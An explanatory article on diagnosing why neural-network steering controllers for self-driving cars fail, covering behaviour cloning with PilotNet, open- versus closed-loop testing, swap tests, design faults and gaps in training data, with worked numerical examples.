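# Finding out why a neural network steered wrongly: network design, training data, outliers and the road

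## How a learned steering controller works and what it means to find the cause of its failure

A learned steering controller is a neural network that turns camera images, sometimes with the car's speed or recent motion, into a steering angle or a path for the car to follow. Small ones keep a car in its lane on a highway, and the largest drive through city traffic. When one steers wrongly, an observer usually sees the car drift out of its lane, whatever the cause. The cause may be how engineers designed and trained the network, scenes missing from its training data, a few bad training samples, or something outside the network, such as a tight bend or worn lane markings.

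The cause matters because different causes need very different repairs. Another thousand hours of recorded driving will not help a network whose input image is too coarse to show the road ahead, and redesigning the network is wasted effort if a few wrong labels caused the trouble. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, which reveals that a system fails, from debugging, which means locating the fault, explaining it and repairing it. The study found plenty of research on testing driving systems but little on debugging them. It also leaves out systems that consist entirely of neural networks, as most learned steering controllers do, partly because such systems have few internal parts that an engineer can inspect.

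### Behaviour cloning, with PilotNet as the example

Most learned steering controllers start from behaviour cloning, training a network to reproduce the recorded actions of a human or expert driver. The idea dates back to at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University used it to train a tiny network called ALVINN. PilotNet, a lane-keeping network that a group at the chip company NVIDIA began building in 2015, is a good running example because the group published a detailed account of how it works, including its mistakes.

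Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe the first version. A human drove a car with cameras behind the windscreen, and a computer stored each image with the steering command given at the time. They wrote the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. This is the curvature of the car's path, which is 0.01 per metre for a bend of 100 m radius and zero on a straight road, where the radius is infinite. During training, the network predicts a curvature from each image, and an algorithm adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 weights to reduce the mean squared error, the average of (predicted curvature − human curvature)² over all images. The group kept only frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and raised the share of bends because the network would otherwise be biased towards driving straight.

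A network trained only on recordings of good driving would let the car slowly drift off the road. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings hold few images of a car about to leave it and few examples of how to get back. The group created the missing examples artificially. Cameras to the left and right of the central one show the road as if the car had shifted sideways, and software warps the images to imitate other shifts and rotations. Each altered image gets a new steering label that would return the car to the right position and heading within two seconds. The warp treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts poles, trees and other cars.

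The later paper *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers learned that sideways shifts alone were not enough. They first tried the network on a small wheeled robot, which followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off it. They suspected that the network could recover from being off to one side but not from pointing in the wrong direction. So they added rotated images with matching steering labels, and the robot stayed on the path. This small but complete diagnosis consisted of a suspected cause, a single change and a result, although the paper mentions no repeat runs.

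The early network output a steering command directly, but the same steering angle produces different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. By 2020 PilotNet output a desired path instead, and a separate control system turned the wheel to follow it. The training target had also changed, from the path the human drove to the centre line of the lane as marked by human labellers. With prediction and control separated, a car can leave its lane because the network predicted a bad path or because the control system followed a good one badly. One fault can also hide the other. When the group improved its control system to follow the predicted path more closely, it found flaws in the predictions that the earlier version had smoothed over.

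### The larger models of 2025 and 2026

Driving models have grown enormously since then. *AgentMoT*, by Huang, Chua and colleagues (2026), describes a model that takes in images, laser distance measurements, speed and navigation instructions, and produces a path of six points covering the next three seconds. Before producing the path, it can also reason about the scene in language or predict how the traffic will move. It completed 85% of the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, without an infraction. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) also links reasoning about a scene to the path it produces. Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, over 100,000 times as many as the first PilotNet. A sponsored report on an industry summit, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), says NVIDIA compresses it to about 2 billion for use in a car.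 There it runs beside a conventional driving system, and another layer of software chooses between their paths. Carmakers are buying such systems. *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, by Lambert (2026), reports that Mercedes-Benz signed a production deal in September 2026 to put Wayve's AI Driver into cars within two years. These models still learn much of their driving from recordings, and most still pass a path to a separate controller, so the description of PilotNet still applies, but faults can occur in more places.

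### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test feeds recorded driving to the network and compares its predictions with what the human driver did. The next image comes from the recording whatever the network predicts. In a closed-loop test, the network drives on a road or in a simulator, so its errors change what its cameras show next. Open-loop tests therefore cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or the ability to recover, according to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

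An average error can be misleading, because two steering errors with the same mean squared error can move a car by very different amounts. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a straight lane 3.6 m wide has 0.9 m of room on each side. If the network's output is off by a curvature of 0.001 per metre, the curvature of a circle with a radius of one kilometre, and the error keeps its sign and nothing corrects it, the car drifts sideways by about ½ × 0.001 × s² after s metres. The drift is 0.8 m after 40 m, and a wheel reaches the lane boundary after about 42 m, or two seconds at 20 m/s. If the error keeps its size but flips its sign every 2 m, the mean squared error is the same, but the drift after 40 m is only 4 cm.

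Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how weakly a network's prediction error is linked to how well it drives. They trained 45 networks with different data, designs and training settings, saved each at several stages of training, and tested them all in CARLA, a driving simulator. Among the better half, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a size of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect link. It rose to 0.77 when the error also covered images from side cameras, which show the road as it looks from a car that is off its line. Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, yet one crashed in every trial, typically by mistiming a turn or taking it in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trips. An error measure that added up mistakes over successive moments, designed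 to detect the steady bias in the example above, did not improve the correlation.

Later work mostly supports this. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the 2018 study with 82 model variants on longer and busier routes. The correlation with driving performance fell from 0.65 to 0.22 for one of the best 2018 measures, which is based only on whether the network chose left, straight or right, although they used a broader driving score. Part of their explanation is that recorded driving is nearly all uneventful, so averaging hides errors in the few moments that matter. Another part is that an error of the same size can be harmless toward one side of the car but cause a collision toward the other.

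Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found that NAVSIM scores ranked eight systems in almost the same order as their closed-loop driving did (a rank correlation of 0.90). NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark that checks each planned path for collisions, road departures and progress. Distance from the human's path was a much weaker predictor. The paper reports a correlation of −0.36 for seven systems, but the seven pairs of numbers in its table give −0.14. With so few systems, none of these figures is precise. In *DriveE2E* (2025), however, the model with the largest prediction error of the five tested also drove worst, and two with small errors drove well.

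A good open-loop result therefore establishes rather little, though a bad one is a useful warning. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators. Four of these models had planned 86–95% of turns successfully in open-loop scoring on NAVSIM, but when they had to drive in the simulators, they passed between 9% and 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. More training on recordings does not necessarily help. In *Lao Siji* (2026), an adaptation of the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, the version trained longer on recorded driving had the smallest open-loop error of its family but added the most at-fault failures.

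### Measuring a failure

Before anyone can look for the cause of a failure, someone has to fix what counts as one. In the 2016 simulator tests of PilotNet, a failure occurred when the virtual car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre. The simulator then put the car back, and the group charged six seconds for each such intervention:

autonomy = (1 − 6 × number of interventions / test time in seconds) × 100%

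Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90%. By 2020 the group had a stricter and more natural rule for its simulator, under which a failure occurs when any wheel touches the lane boundary. The two rules can give different results for the same drive. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.6 m lane touches the boundary when it is 0.9 m off centre, which is too small a deviation to count as a failure under the old rule. In a much wider lane, the car would fail the old rule first. On real roads the usual measure is the human takeover, which depends partly on how nervous the driver is.

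Any of these rules can be used to calculate the mean distance between failures, which is the distance driven divided by the number of failures. Early PilotNet averaged about 10 km on a highway, and the mid-2020 version about 500 km. Estimating such figures precisely takes a lot of driving. The 2020 account mentions a highway trip of about 1,300 km with a single intervention. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, one failure in 1,300 km gives a 95% interval of about 230 km to 50,000 km for the true mean distance.

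A failure in this sense begins with a wrong steering output, and the departure follows, often seconds later. Gao and colleagues show how hard the beginning can be to notice. In one of the three simulators, they started the car from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds before each turn. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts had headings within 2° of those that succeeded, yet two in five of these still failed. The successful and failed drives diverged inside the junction, where a heading error of a few degrees grew because the model corrected it too little.

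By the time a wheel touches the line, the camera shows the road from an odd angle at the edge of the lane, and such views are rare in most training data. Someone who examines only that last image is likely to blame the data, whatever the actual cause. It is better to examine the earliest moment at which the network's output differs from what a good driver would have done. A reference controller, such as a conventional controller that receives the car's true position in the lane, can provide the steering to compare against.

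### Four families of cause

The candidates fall into four groups.

- A design fault is a flaw in the network's structure, inputs, outputs, loss (the error that training minimises) or training settings that more good data of the same kind would not remove. PilotNet once worked from images so coarse that an off-ramp ahead was barely visible, and its predicted path could swerve just before the ramp. More hours of equally coarse video would have added no detail.
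- A coverage gap is a kind of situation that the car meets in use and that the training data contain rarely or not at all. The PilotNet group prepared a demonstration in Las Vegas with data from the demonstration course, recorded during a rainy spell. When the sun came out the car drove worse.
- Outliers are single odd cases. A training outlier is a sample that is mislabelled, corrupted or far from the rest. PilotNet's predicted path used to jiggle from frame to frame, and the group traced this to wrong labels. The counterpart on the road is a novel input, a scene unlike anything in the training data, such as a lorry lying on its side across two lanes.
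- An outside factor is a property of the road, light, weather or vehicle that contributes to a failure and is not part of the network or its data. A tight bend with a slippery surface can carry a car wide even if the network asks for the right path.

### The swap test

The most useful definition of a cause is counterfactual: one of these factors caused a failure if the failure would not have occurred, or would have been rarer, had that factor alone been different. A swap test checks this by changing one suspected cause, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the failure goes away. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents, counting a step as responsible for a failure if replacing it and re-running everything after it changes the outcome.

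Simulators make such swaps easy. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes one object at a time from a CARLA scene, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much that object mattered by the resulting change in driving.

Gao and colleagues swapped the state of the car and the path it received. In turns that a model normally passes, they rotated the car by 4° at the entry to the junction. Depending on the model, this made it fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 or 14 of 44 turns, whereas moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. In failed turns, they rotated each planned path by the car's current heading error, typically a degree or two, which rescued 36 of 71 turns. A rotation of the same size in a random direction rescued only 3 of 71, which is convincing evidence that the correction did more than jolt the car out of its failure.

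The swap test shows that an uncorrected heading error caused many of these failures, but not why the models correct too little. The researchers acknowledge that the reason could be the models' design, their training data or both. Failures may also come from outside the network. When the researchers replaced the separate control system in one simulator, their own model passed only half as many of the turns.

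### Failure rates and seeds

The definition includes "or would have been rarer" because the same model can pass or fail the same turn depending on where it starts. Of the models that Gao and colleagues started from eight positions, most passed from some positions and failed from others on 23–41% of turns. If an engineer changes the training data, repeats one failed drive and sees it succeed, the new data may be the cause, or the car may have entered the junction half a degree straighter. The engineer therefore has to compare failure rates over many drives. A drop from three failures in ten drives to one in ten could easily be chance, while a drop from fifteen in fifty to five in fifty is much less likely to be.

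Testing a change to the design or the data requires training a new network. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the samples, which are fixed by a number called the seed. The same code and data with another seed produce a different network, which may drive noticeably better or worse. A hundred drives with one network from before a change and one from after it are therefore good evidence of how those two networks differ, but much weaker evidence of what the change did. A better comparison trains several networks with different seeds both with and without the change, though this is expensive for large models. Swaps that alter only the scene or the car's position avoid the problem because the same network can drive in both conditions, so it makes sense to try them first.

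It is also hard to change one factor while holding the rest fixed. Gao and colleagues gave their model further training on new examples of recovering from errors, with deliberately disturbed route information. On one benchmark, two versions of this training raised the share of turns passed by 8 and 9 percentage points, averaged over three seeds. But the new examples also meant extra training time, and a control network that trained equally long without any new data achieved most of the same gain. The control was run with only one seed, so the matter isn't settled, but the researchers no longer credit the disturbed routes with the gain.

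### Confounders and joint causes

Crash records and driving logs are harder to interpret, because nobody chose what to vary. A confounder is something that influences both the suspected cause and the failure, and so makes them occur together even if one doesn't cause the other. Suppose a car fails four times per 100 km on narrow roads and once per 100 km on wide ones, whatever the state of the lane markings, and that 80% of the distance with worn markings is on narrow roads, against 20% of the distance with fresh markings. The log will then show 3.4 failures per 100 km with worn markings and 1.6 with fresh ones. Worn markings will look about twice as dangerous, even though repainting them wouldn't prevent any failures. Comparing narrow roads only with narrow roads corrects the error, but this is possible only if road width was recorded. Lane shape is a frequent confounder, since sharp bends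 are both hard to drive and rare in training data. A swap test avoids confounding because the experimenter decides which drives get worn markings.

Finally, a failure can need two causes at once. Imagine a network that misses 20% of off-ramps when its images are coarse and its training data contain few ramps, but only 2% if either flaw is corrected. Each correction alone removes 18 percentage points, so both flaws are causes, and neither is more real than the other. Their effects can't be added, because the sum of 36 points is more than the total error. In other cases, either flaw alone is enough to produce the failure. Correcting just one then changes nothing, and an engineer who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. The effect appears only when both are corrected, so a thorough comparison covers all four combinations of correcting or keeping each flaw.

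If each cause needs a single figure, the Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the effect of correcting that cause over the possible orders of correction. In the off-ramp example, the coarse images and the thin data get 9 points each. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applied the method to simulated agent failures with a known pair of interacting steps, and the two steps received almost equal values, 0.44 and 0.45.

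## Faults in the network's design and training settings

A network has a design fault for a set of scenes if training cannot make it steer correctly in all of them, even with unlimited good recordings of those scenes. Let x(s) be the input that scene s produces, f(x(s), w) the network's steering with weights w, and A(s) the range of steering that keeps the car safely on course. The network has the fault if such training never reaches weights w that put f(x(s), w) inside A(s) for every scene s in the set.

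The network's input may lack the information needed to steer correctly. If two scenes produce the same input but need different steering, no network can be right in both. Even when the input is sufficient, the network's structure may be too limited to compute the correct steering from it. Sometimes good weights exist, but the loss or the training settings lead training to other weights. Most real design faults make correct steering rarer or harder to learn, but not impossible.

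### Image resolution

Early versions of PilotNet swerved at off-ramps, and Bojarski and colleagues suspected that the network's view of the ramp was too coarse. Its input was a 209×65-pixel image that software had cropped and shrunk from a much sharper camera picture. This image had about 3.9 pixels per degree horizontally and 5.9 vertically, so the full moon would have been two pixels wide. Making the whole image five times finer in each direction would have needed 25 times the computation, so the researchers sharpened mainly the distant part. Each pixel in the new 209×113-pixel image averages a small area of the camera picture. These areas shrink steadily towards the horizon, where the image is twice as fine horizontally and eight times as fine vertically as before.

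Vertical resolution matters most because distant road takes up very few rows. For a camera 1.5 m above flat ground, the road 90 to 100 m ahead fills about half a row of the old image and nearly two rows of the new one.

The group searched for the best proportions using 20 hours of training recordings, then confirmed them with 260 hours. In simulation, the mean distance between failures rose by about 50%, but the network needed 70% more computation. The car itself also stopped swerving and drove smoothly where lanes split.

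The change worked both in the simulator and on the road, which is good evidence that the input image was at fault. It is weaker evidence that the missing detail was the whole problem, because a taller image also gives the network more internal values to work with. Training on the old image stretched to 209×113 pixels would be a useful control, because stretching adds size but no detail. The account includes no such control and no repeats of the comparison with other seeds.

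Higher resolution isn't always better. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) studied a network that turns six camera images into an internal grid of the surroundings, seen from above. A planner then uses the grid's cells to choose a path. They hid the outer cells on the left and right, merged neighbouring cells into blocks, and tested each version on the simulated routes of Bench2Drive.

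| Cells available to the planner | Routes completed without infraction | Average path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 36% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60 | 42% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30 | 48% | 1.43 m |
| 25 × 15 | 57% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12 | 41% | 1.73 m |

Reducing the full grid to 25 × 15 cells raised the success rate by 21 percentage points but barely changed the open-loop error. The researchers think a planner with 10,000 cells learns accidental links between distant landmarks and the driver's actions. Hiding the outer cells only during the test, without retraining, raised success from 36% to 41%, which supports this explanation quite directly.

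Unlike PilotNet's image, which had too little detail, this fine grid contains everything that the coarse one does. Good weights for the fine grid probably exist, but training on this amount of data doesn't find them. Training on much more varied data might find them, in which case the grid and the data are joint causes.

### Missing inputs

A network may lack an input it needs. The driver-assistance software openpilot receives no route, so it cannot determine which way to turn at an intersection. In the *Lao Siji* tests, the shipped version failed 247 of 433 scenes in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator built from recordings of real roads. In 132 of them it left the road or the route. A version with a route input and further training on human driving did so in 56, but the extra training may account for some of the improvement. A more controlled test used the finished model, which stores earlier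 route messages. Clearing this memory during the test increased the number of scenes in which the model left its route from 5 to 16.

The network may also lack information available to the driver who supplies its training examples. In CARLA, this driver is usually a program that can access the exact state of the simulation. If it brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the network gets an image of a clear road with the label "brake". In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) restricted the program to what the network's sensors could detect and made it more cautious where perception is uncertain. They then recorded the same amount of driving and trained the same architecture.

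The main measure, the driving score, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. Over three seeds, the score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on CARLA routes of about 2 km, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on the 150 m routes of Bench2Drive. An engineer could call this fault a missing input or a set of bad labels. Changing the labels was the practical repair because no camera can see through a van.

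The same network steered aggressively towards its next target point when that point lay in the adjacent lane, regardless of traffic. It did this in clear weather on open roads, so Nguyen and colleagues suspected the network and its route input. Giving the network the previous, current and next target points raised its Bench2Drive score from 87.3 to 89.3. The gain on the longer routes was smaller than the variation between seeds.

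A quick check for a missing input is to show a person exactly what the network received. If the person can't tell where to steer either, the input is the first thing to investigate, though networks sometimes use pixel patterns that people cannot see. The same check applies to missing memory, because a single image doesn't show how fast another car is approaching. Speed and past actions are the obvious inputs to add, but they cause other problems.

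### Averaging two valid paths

Suppose a road forks, and half of the recorded drivers go left with a curvature of +0.005 per metre while half go right with −0.005. If the network has no information about the destination, both labels belong to the same image. For an output y, the mean squared error is

½(y − 0.005)² + ½(y + 0.005)² = y² + 0.005²

Suppose half the drivers at a fork go left, with a steering value of +0.005, and half go right, with −0.005. The mean squared error is smallest at an output of y = 0, so the network learns to drive straight at the barrier between the branches. Always going left would be a good answer, but it has twice the error. If 70% of drivers go left, the best output is +0.002, which still lies between the branches. Neither more recordings nor a larger network would help. A network with this fault steers between two sensible paths, and its output shifts with the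 proportion of drivers who chose each one.

Later versions of PilotNet avoid the problem by outputting seven separate paths, including one for each side of a fork. A navigation system chooses among them.

Averaging can worsen steering even if all drivers take the same path at different speeds. Many networks output the car's expected positions at fixed times. On a turn with a radius of 15 m, half of the drivers might still be waiting at the start after three seconds, while the others have driven 15 m around it. The average of the two positions lies about 1.8 m inside the curve. Predicting points at fixed distances along the path avoids this, because waiting and moving drivers share the same path.

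Holtz and colleagues tested this remedy, separating path from speed, alongside diffusion, which turns random noise step by step into one plausible answer instead of an average. Separation cut the rate of path-related infractions from 0.185 to 0.055. Diffusion alone cut it only to 0.147 but reduced speed errors more. The share of routes completed without an infraction was 52% with neither remedy, 57% with separation, 56% with diffusion and 59% with both.

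The harm from averaging depends on the training examples. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) replaced the planning part of three existing models. The new part still imitates the driver's path, but it scores possible speeds for safety instead of copying the driver's speed. The Bench2Drive scores of two older models rose, from 45.8 to 74.3 for UniAD and from 42.4 to 75.0 for VAD. The score of TFv6, the network from *LEAD*, fell slightly from 94.7 to 92.3.

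The researchers' explanation is that the older models learned from a program that drives inconsistently. On three repeats of one route, its speed had an average standard deviation of 3 m/s, while the kind of program that produced TFv6's data drove at exactly the same speeds each time. The explanation is plausible, but TFv6 also has laser sensors and had much less room to improve.

An experiment on UniAD illustrates how a loss and a network's structure can depend on each other. Adding a new speed-scoring loss to UniAD's old planning part lowered the test score from 45.1 to 40.5, but using the same loss with a new planning part raised it to 59.4. Someone who had tried only the new loss would have rejected it. The test had only ten routes, however, so the small fall may be due to chance.

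### Processing delay

A network can compute the right steering command too late. Before the command takes effect, the car travels a distance equal to its speed times the delay, which is 5 m at 90 km/h with a delay of 0.2 s. If those 5 m are the start of a bend with a curvature of 0.01 per metre, the car's heading is already wrong by 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 radians, or nearly 3°. A car with this fault typically turns into bends late, and the problem gets worse with speed.

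In *ANEC* (2023), Khalil and Kwon trained a PilotNet-like network on a human's driving around a simulated track at up to 65 km/h. They scored it using a version of PilotNet's autonomy formula, with a penalty of three or five seconds for crossing a line. The network scored 93.3% at up to 65 km/h but 76.7% at up to 90 km/h, where it left the track eight times. A second network, trained to predict the steering needed a little later, scored 87.2% at the higher speed, and a speed-dependent blend of the two scored 90.6%.

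Khalil and Kwon attribute the failures to delay, but the training recordings stopped at 65 km/h, so a lack of training data at higher speeds could also explain them. Shifting the labels helped without adding examples of fast driving, which supports delay as the cause. However, the shifted labels make the car turn earlier, which would also help if it responds sluggishly or runs wide at speed. Adding an artificial delay at 65 km/h and pausing the simulator at 90 km/h while the network computes would be more decisive tests.

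Some simulators always pause in this way, which hides the fault completely. One is the simulator that Maaß (2021) used for the steering experiments described below, in *End-to-End Deep Learning for Lane Keeping of Self-Driving Cars*. Run times differ greatly between networks. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 19.2 milliseconds for its own network and 528.3 milliseconds for a competitor, Hydra-NeXt. At 20 m/s, a car covers 0.4 m in the shorter time and over 10 m in the longer. Hydra-NeXt at least outputs a path, which a separate controller can keep following while the network computes the next one.

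### Learning rate and other settings

Training moves the weights in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. If a single weight is off by e and the loss is ½e², each step multiplies e by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 2.5, the factor is −1.5, so the error grows at every step. With η = 0.0001, about 90% of the error remains after 1,000 steps.

Training can be just as sensitive to other settings. Maaß trained a network on sequences of 1, 3, 5 and 10 images, and only the sequences of 3 produced a network that could drive. With the other lengths, either the loss never settled or the network gave nearly the same output for every image, close to the average of the labels. Plain squared error didn't work either, because most labels were near zero, so Maaß had to give large steering changes more weight.

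A network often steers wrongly even on its own training images if it has poorly chosen training settings or is too small. It therefore makes sense to try a few learning rates before concluding that the network is too small.

### Enlarging the network

A network has too little capacity if it has too few weights, or too narrow a connection between its parts, to represent the right steering for all scenes. Extra training on bends may then make it steer worse on straights. An engineer can test for this by training the original network and a larger version on the same data, with several seeds each, and comparing their errors on the training images and their driving. If the larger network does no better on either measure, and its settings are sound, capacity is probably not the problem.

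Nguyen and colleagues ran such a comparison with the part of TFv6 that processes images. With the same sensors and three seeds each, the larger version completed 86.8% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, against 82.1% for the smaller one. The smaller version's results had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across seeds, so the gain is likely but not certain. In *Lao Siji*, which used 433 scenes and scores between 0 and 1, the researchers disregarded differences below 0.020 with three seeds and below 0.034 with one as too small to count.

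An improvement from enlarging the network is harder to interpret than a lack of improvement. It doesn't prove that the original network was incapable, because a larger one may also perform better despite sparse data or wrong labels. A larger network may also need a different learning rate, and it takes longer to run, which delays the steering.

The total number of weights can also hide a bottleneck. In the predecessor of TFv6, a large planning stage passed its result to a small final stage, which had only 64 internal values and also received the target point. Removing the small stage and supplying the target point earlier raised the score on the 2 km routes from 34.1 to 40.7.

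When more data stopped improving PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues routinely tried a larger network as a check. They often found that the plateau came from corrupt training data rather than the network's size, and performance rose again once they fixed the bugs.

### Training on the failing scenes

The other main test is to train the network on the scenes in which it failed. An engineer labels the frames from just before the failure with a reference controller's steering, adds them to the usual data and trains again. The frames need to appear often enough in training to affect the average loss, because a hundred frames among millions hardly change it.

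If the network still can't reproduce the correct steering on these frames, more recordings of the same kind are unlikely to help. The possible causes are then the design, the inputs, the training settings and contradictory labels. In the fork example, the mean squared error on the fork images can't fall below 0.005², however large the network is. Searching for nearly identical frames with different labels would reveal the contradiction. Adding the destination as an input would remove it and lower the error.

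If the network fits the frames, it has enough capacity for those scenes, but it may still generalise poorly, since a network can memorise a particular tree beside a particular ramp. Even the first PilotNet, with 250,000 weights, could probably memorise a few hundred frames. The engineer should therefore test the network on other drives, held back from training, past the same ramp and past different ramps. The network also has to drive in closed loop, because even a perfect fit to recorded steering does not show the effects of processing delay.

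*Lao Siji* describes a nearly full version of this test. The researchers let their model drive in simulation, collected the positions it got itself into, and trained it on corrected paths from those positions. They left the image-processing part unchanged and trained only about 5% of the model's parameters. In separate test scenes, the model left the road or the route in 16 scenes after this training, down from 56. The model therefore already had enough capacity and image detail to avoid most of those failures, but lacked examples of recovery.

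### A steering offset: is the car or the design at fault?

Pareigis and Maaß, in *Robust Neural Network for Sim-to-Real Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022), trained a copy of PilotNet to follow a simple road in CARLA. They then shifted every steering command 7.5° to the left to simulate misaligned steering. The car's average distance from the correct line rose from 0.11 m to 0.98 m. With a modified network, PilotNetΔ, it rose only from 0.55 m to 0.57 m.

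The original network maps one image to one steering angle. To drive straight despite the steering offset, it has to output 7.5° to the right, but it does so only when the image shows the car well to the left of its line. The car therefore settles about a metre to the left, where the network's correction cancels the offset. PilotNetΔ takes three successive images and outputs a change in the steering angle, which the software adds to the previous angle. With this method, which control engineers call integral action, the changes accumulate until the car looks correctly placed, whatever the offset.

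Besides its different output, PilotNetΔ had a different loss and nearly 6,000 extra training images of the car returning to its line, according to Maaß's thesis. Training the original network on such images might teach it to correct more strongly and so settle closer to the line, but it would still need some displacement to produce any correction. In a more specific test, Maaß fed the current absolute steering angle back into PilotNetΔ as an extra input, and the network behaved like the original again. This suggests that the link between image and absolute angle is the reason for the original's behaviour, though the thesis gives no figures for the test.

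The car and the network's design are both causes under the swap test, because either straightening the steering or changing the network removes the failure. If a car's steering offset is constant, more training data from that car would also remove it, because the network would learn the extra angle. But the offset varies in the miniature cars that motivated the research, so the same image needs different labels on different days, and Maaß rightly rejects such data as contradictory. Since more data can't fix the failure in that case, the one-image network meets the definition of a design fault.

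In a full-sized car, whether the vehicle or the controller is at fault depends on what the controller is supposed to tolerate. An offset far outside the carmaker's limits is a fault of the vehicle. But a steady side wind or a sloping road also pushes a car to one side, and Maaß estimates that even a 2° offset would move this network's car by about half a metre. A steering controller that can't remove a small constant error is badly designed, even if the car is also out of adjustment. PilotNetΔ is not yet a good replacement, because without an offset it strayed five times as far from the line as the original.

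### Comparing architectures on benchmarks

Outputting direct control commands is not a design fault in itself. On Bench2Drive, which compares designs on the same routes, the direct-control network from *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* scored 77.9, while Hydra-NeXt, which outputs paths, scored 73.9. An earlier direct-control network scored 59.5.

Rankings rarely isolate the effect of a network's design, however. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that many older entries on Bench2Drive learned from one driving program, while several newer ones learned from a much stronger one. Nguyen and colleagues gained 11.5 points on their longer routes by changing only the training examples, a larger gain than many architecture changes produce.

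Which of two designs performs better can also depend on the amount of training data. In experiments by Holtz and colleagues, a planner that outputs a single answer did slightly better than a diffusion planner when data were scarce. Beyond about 8,000 training scenes, the single-answer planner improved more slowly, while the diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate as before and clearly overtook it.

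*Lao Siji* compared how planners failed as well as how they scored. Four planners with very different architectures, none trained in AlpaSim, each failed at least half of the scenes, and they left the road or the route in 52–68% of their failures. Two models trained in the simulator failed only 63 and 35 of the 433 scenes, and both left the road or the route in 46% of their failures. When such different designs fail in the same way, their differences can't explain it, but something they share could, such as never having trained on the results of their own mistakes.

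## Gaps in the training data

A well-designed network can be trained on thousands of hours of recordings that still lack the few scenes that matter. Coverage describes which situations the recordings contain, and it means little until someone names the conditions to check. For steering, the obvious conditions are the road's curvature, the car's speed, its position in the lane, its heading relative to the lane, and the light.

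Suppose an engineer divides these five conditions into seven, four, five, five and three ranges, giving 2,100 combinations, or cells. Coverage is the share of the deployed car's driving that falls into cells with at least a set number of separate training scenes, perhaps 50. The scenes have to be separate because a network learns little more about other bends from 300 laps through one bend than from the first few.

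Even very large datasets contain little data on some driving conditions. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained networks on up to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings from more than ten countries. Only 4% of the data came from rural roads, 9% from night driving and 5% from snow or ice. If these conditions occurred independently, the whole dataset would hold about an hour and a half of night driving on snowy or icy rural roads. Less than five minutes of that would be turns, which make up 5.2% of the data.

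A network can sometimes handle a type of scenario that is missing from its training data. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted about 30,000 hours of driving into 23 types of scenario. They withheld two types from training, passing an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. A network trained on 50,000 examples of the other types had larger errors on the withheld types than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million examples, the difference largely disappeared, apparently because the network could combine fast driving and obstacle avoidance after learning them separately. Counting the scenes of each type can therefore show an engineer which gaps might have caused an error, but confirming that one did requires a test.

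### How an average hides a gap

Consider an invented dataset of 100 hours. The road is nearly straight for 95 hours, gently curved for 4 and sharply curved for 1, and 54 minutes of that last hour are bends to the right. The sharp bends have a radius of 50 m, or a curvature of 0.02 per metre. On sharp left bends, the network steers only half as much as it should. A test on recordings with the same mix might give these results:

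| Road | Hours | Average error (1/m) | Contribution to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight | 95 | 0.0005 | 0.000475 |
| Gently curved | 4 | 0.001 | 0.000040 |
| Sharp right | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.000018 |
| Sharp left | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.000010 |

The overall average is 0.000543. If the network steered as well on sharp left bends as on sharp right ones, the average would fall to 0.000535, a 1.5% improvement that an engineer could easily attribute to a different random seed. The difference matters much more on the road, where an uncorrected error of 0.01 per metre takes a car with 0.9 m of room on each side to the lane boundary after about 13 m.

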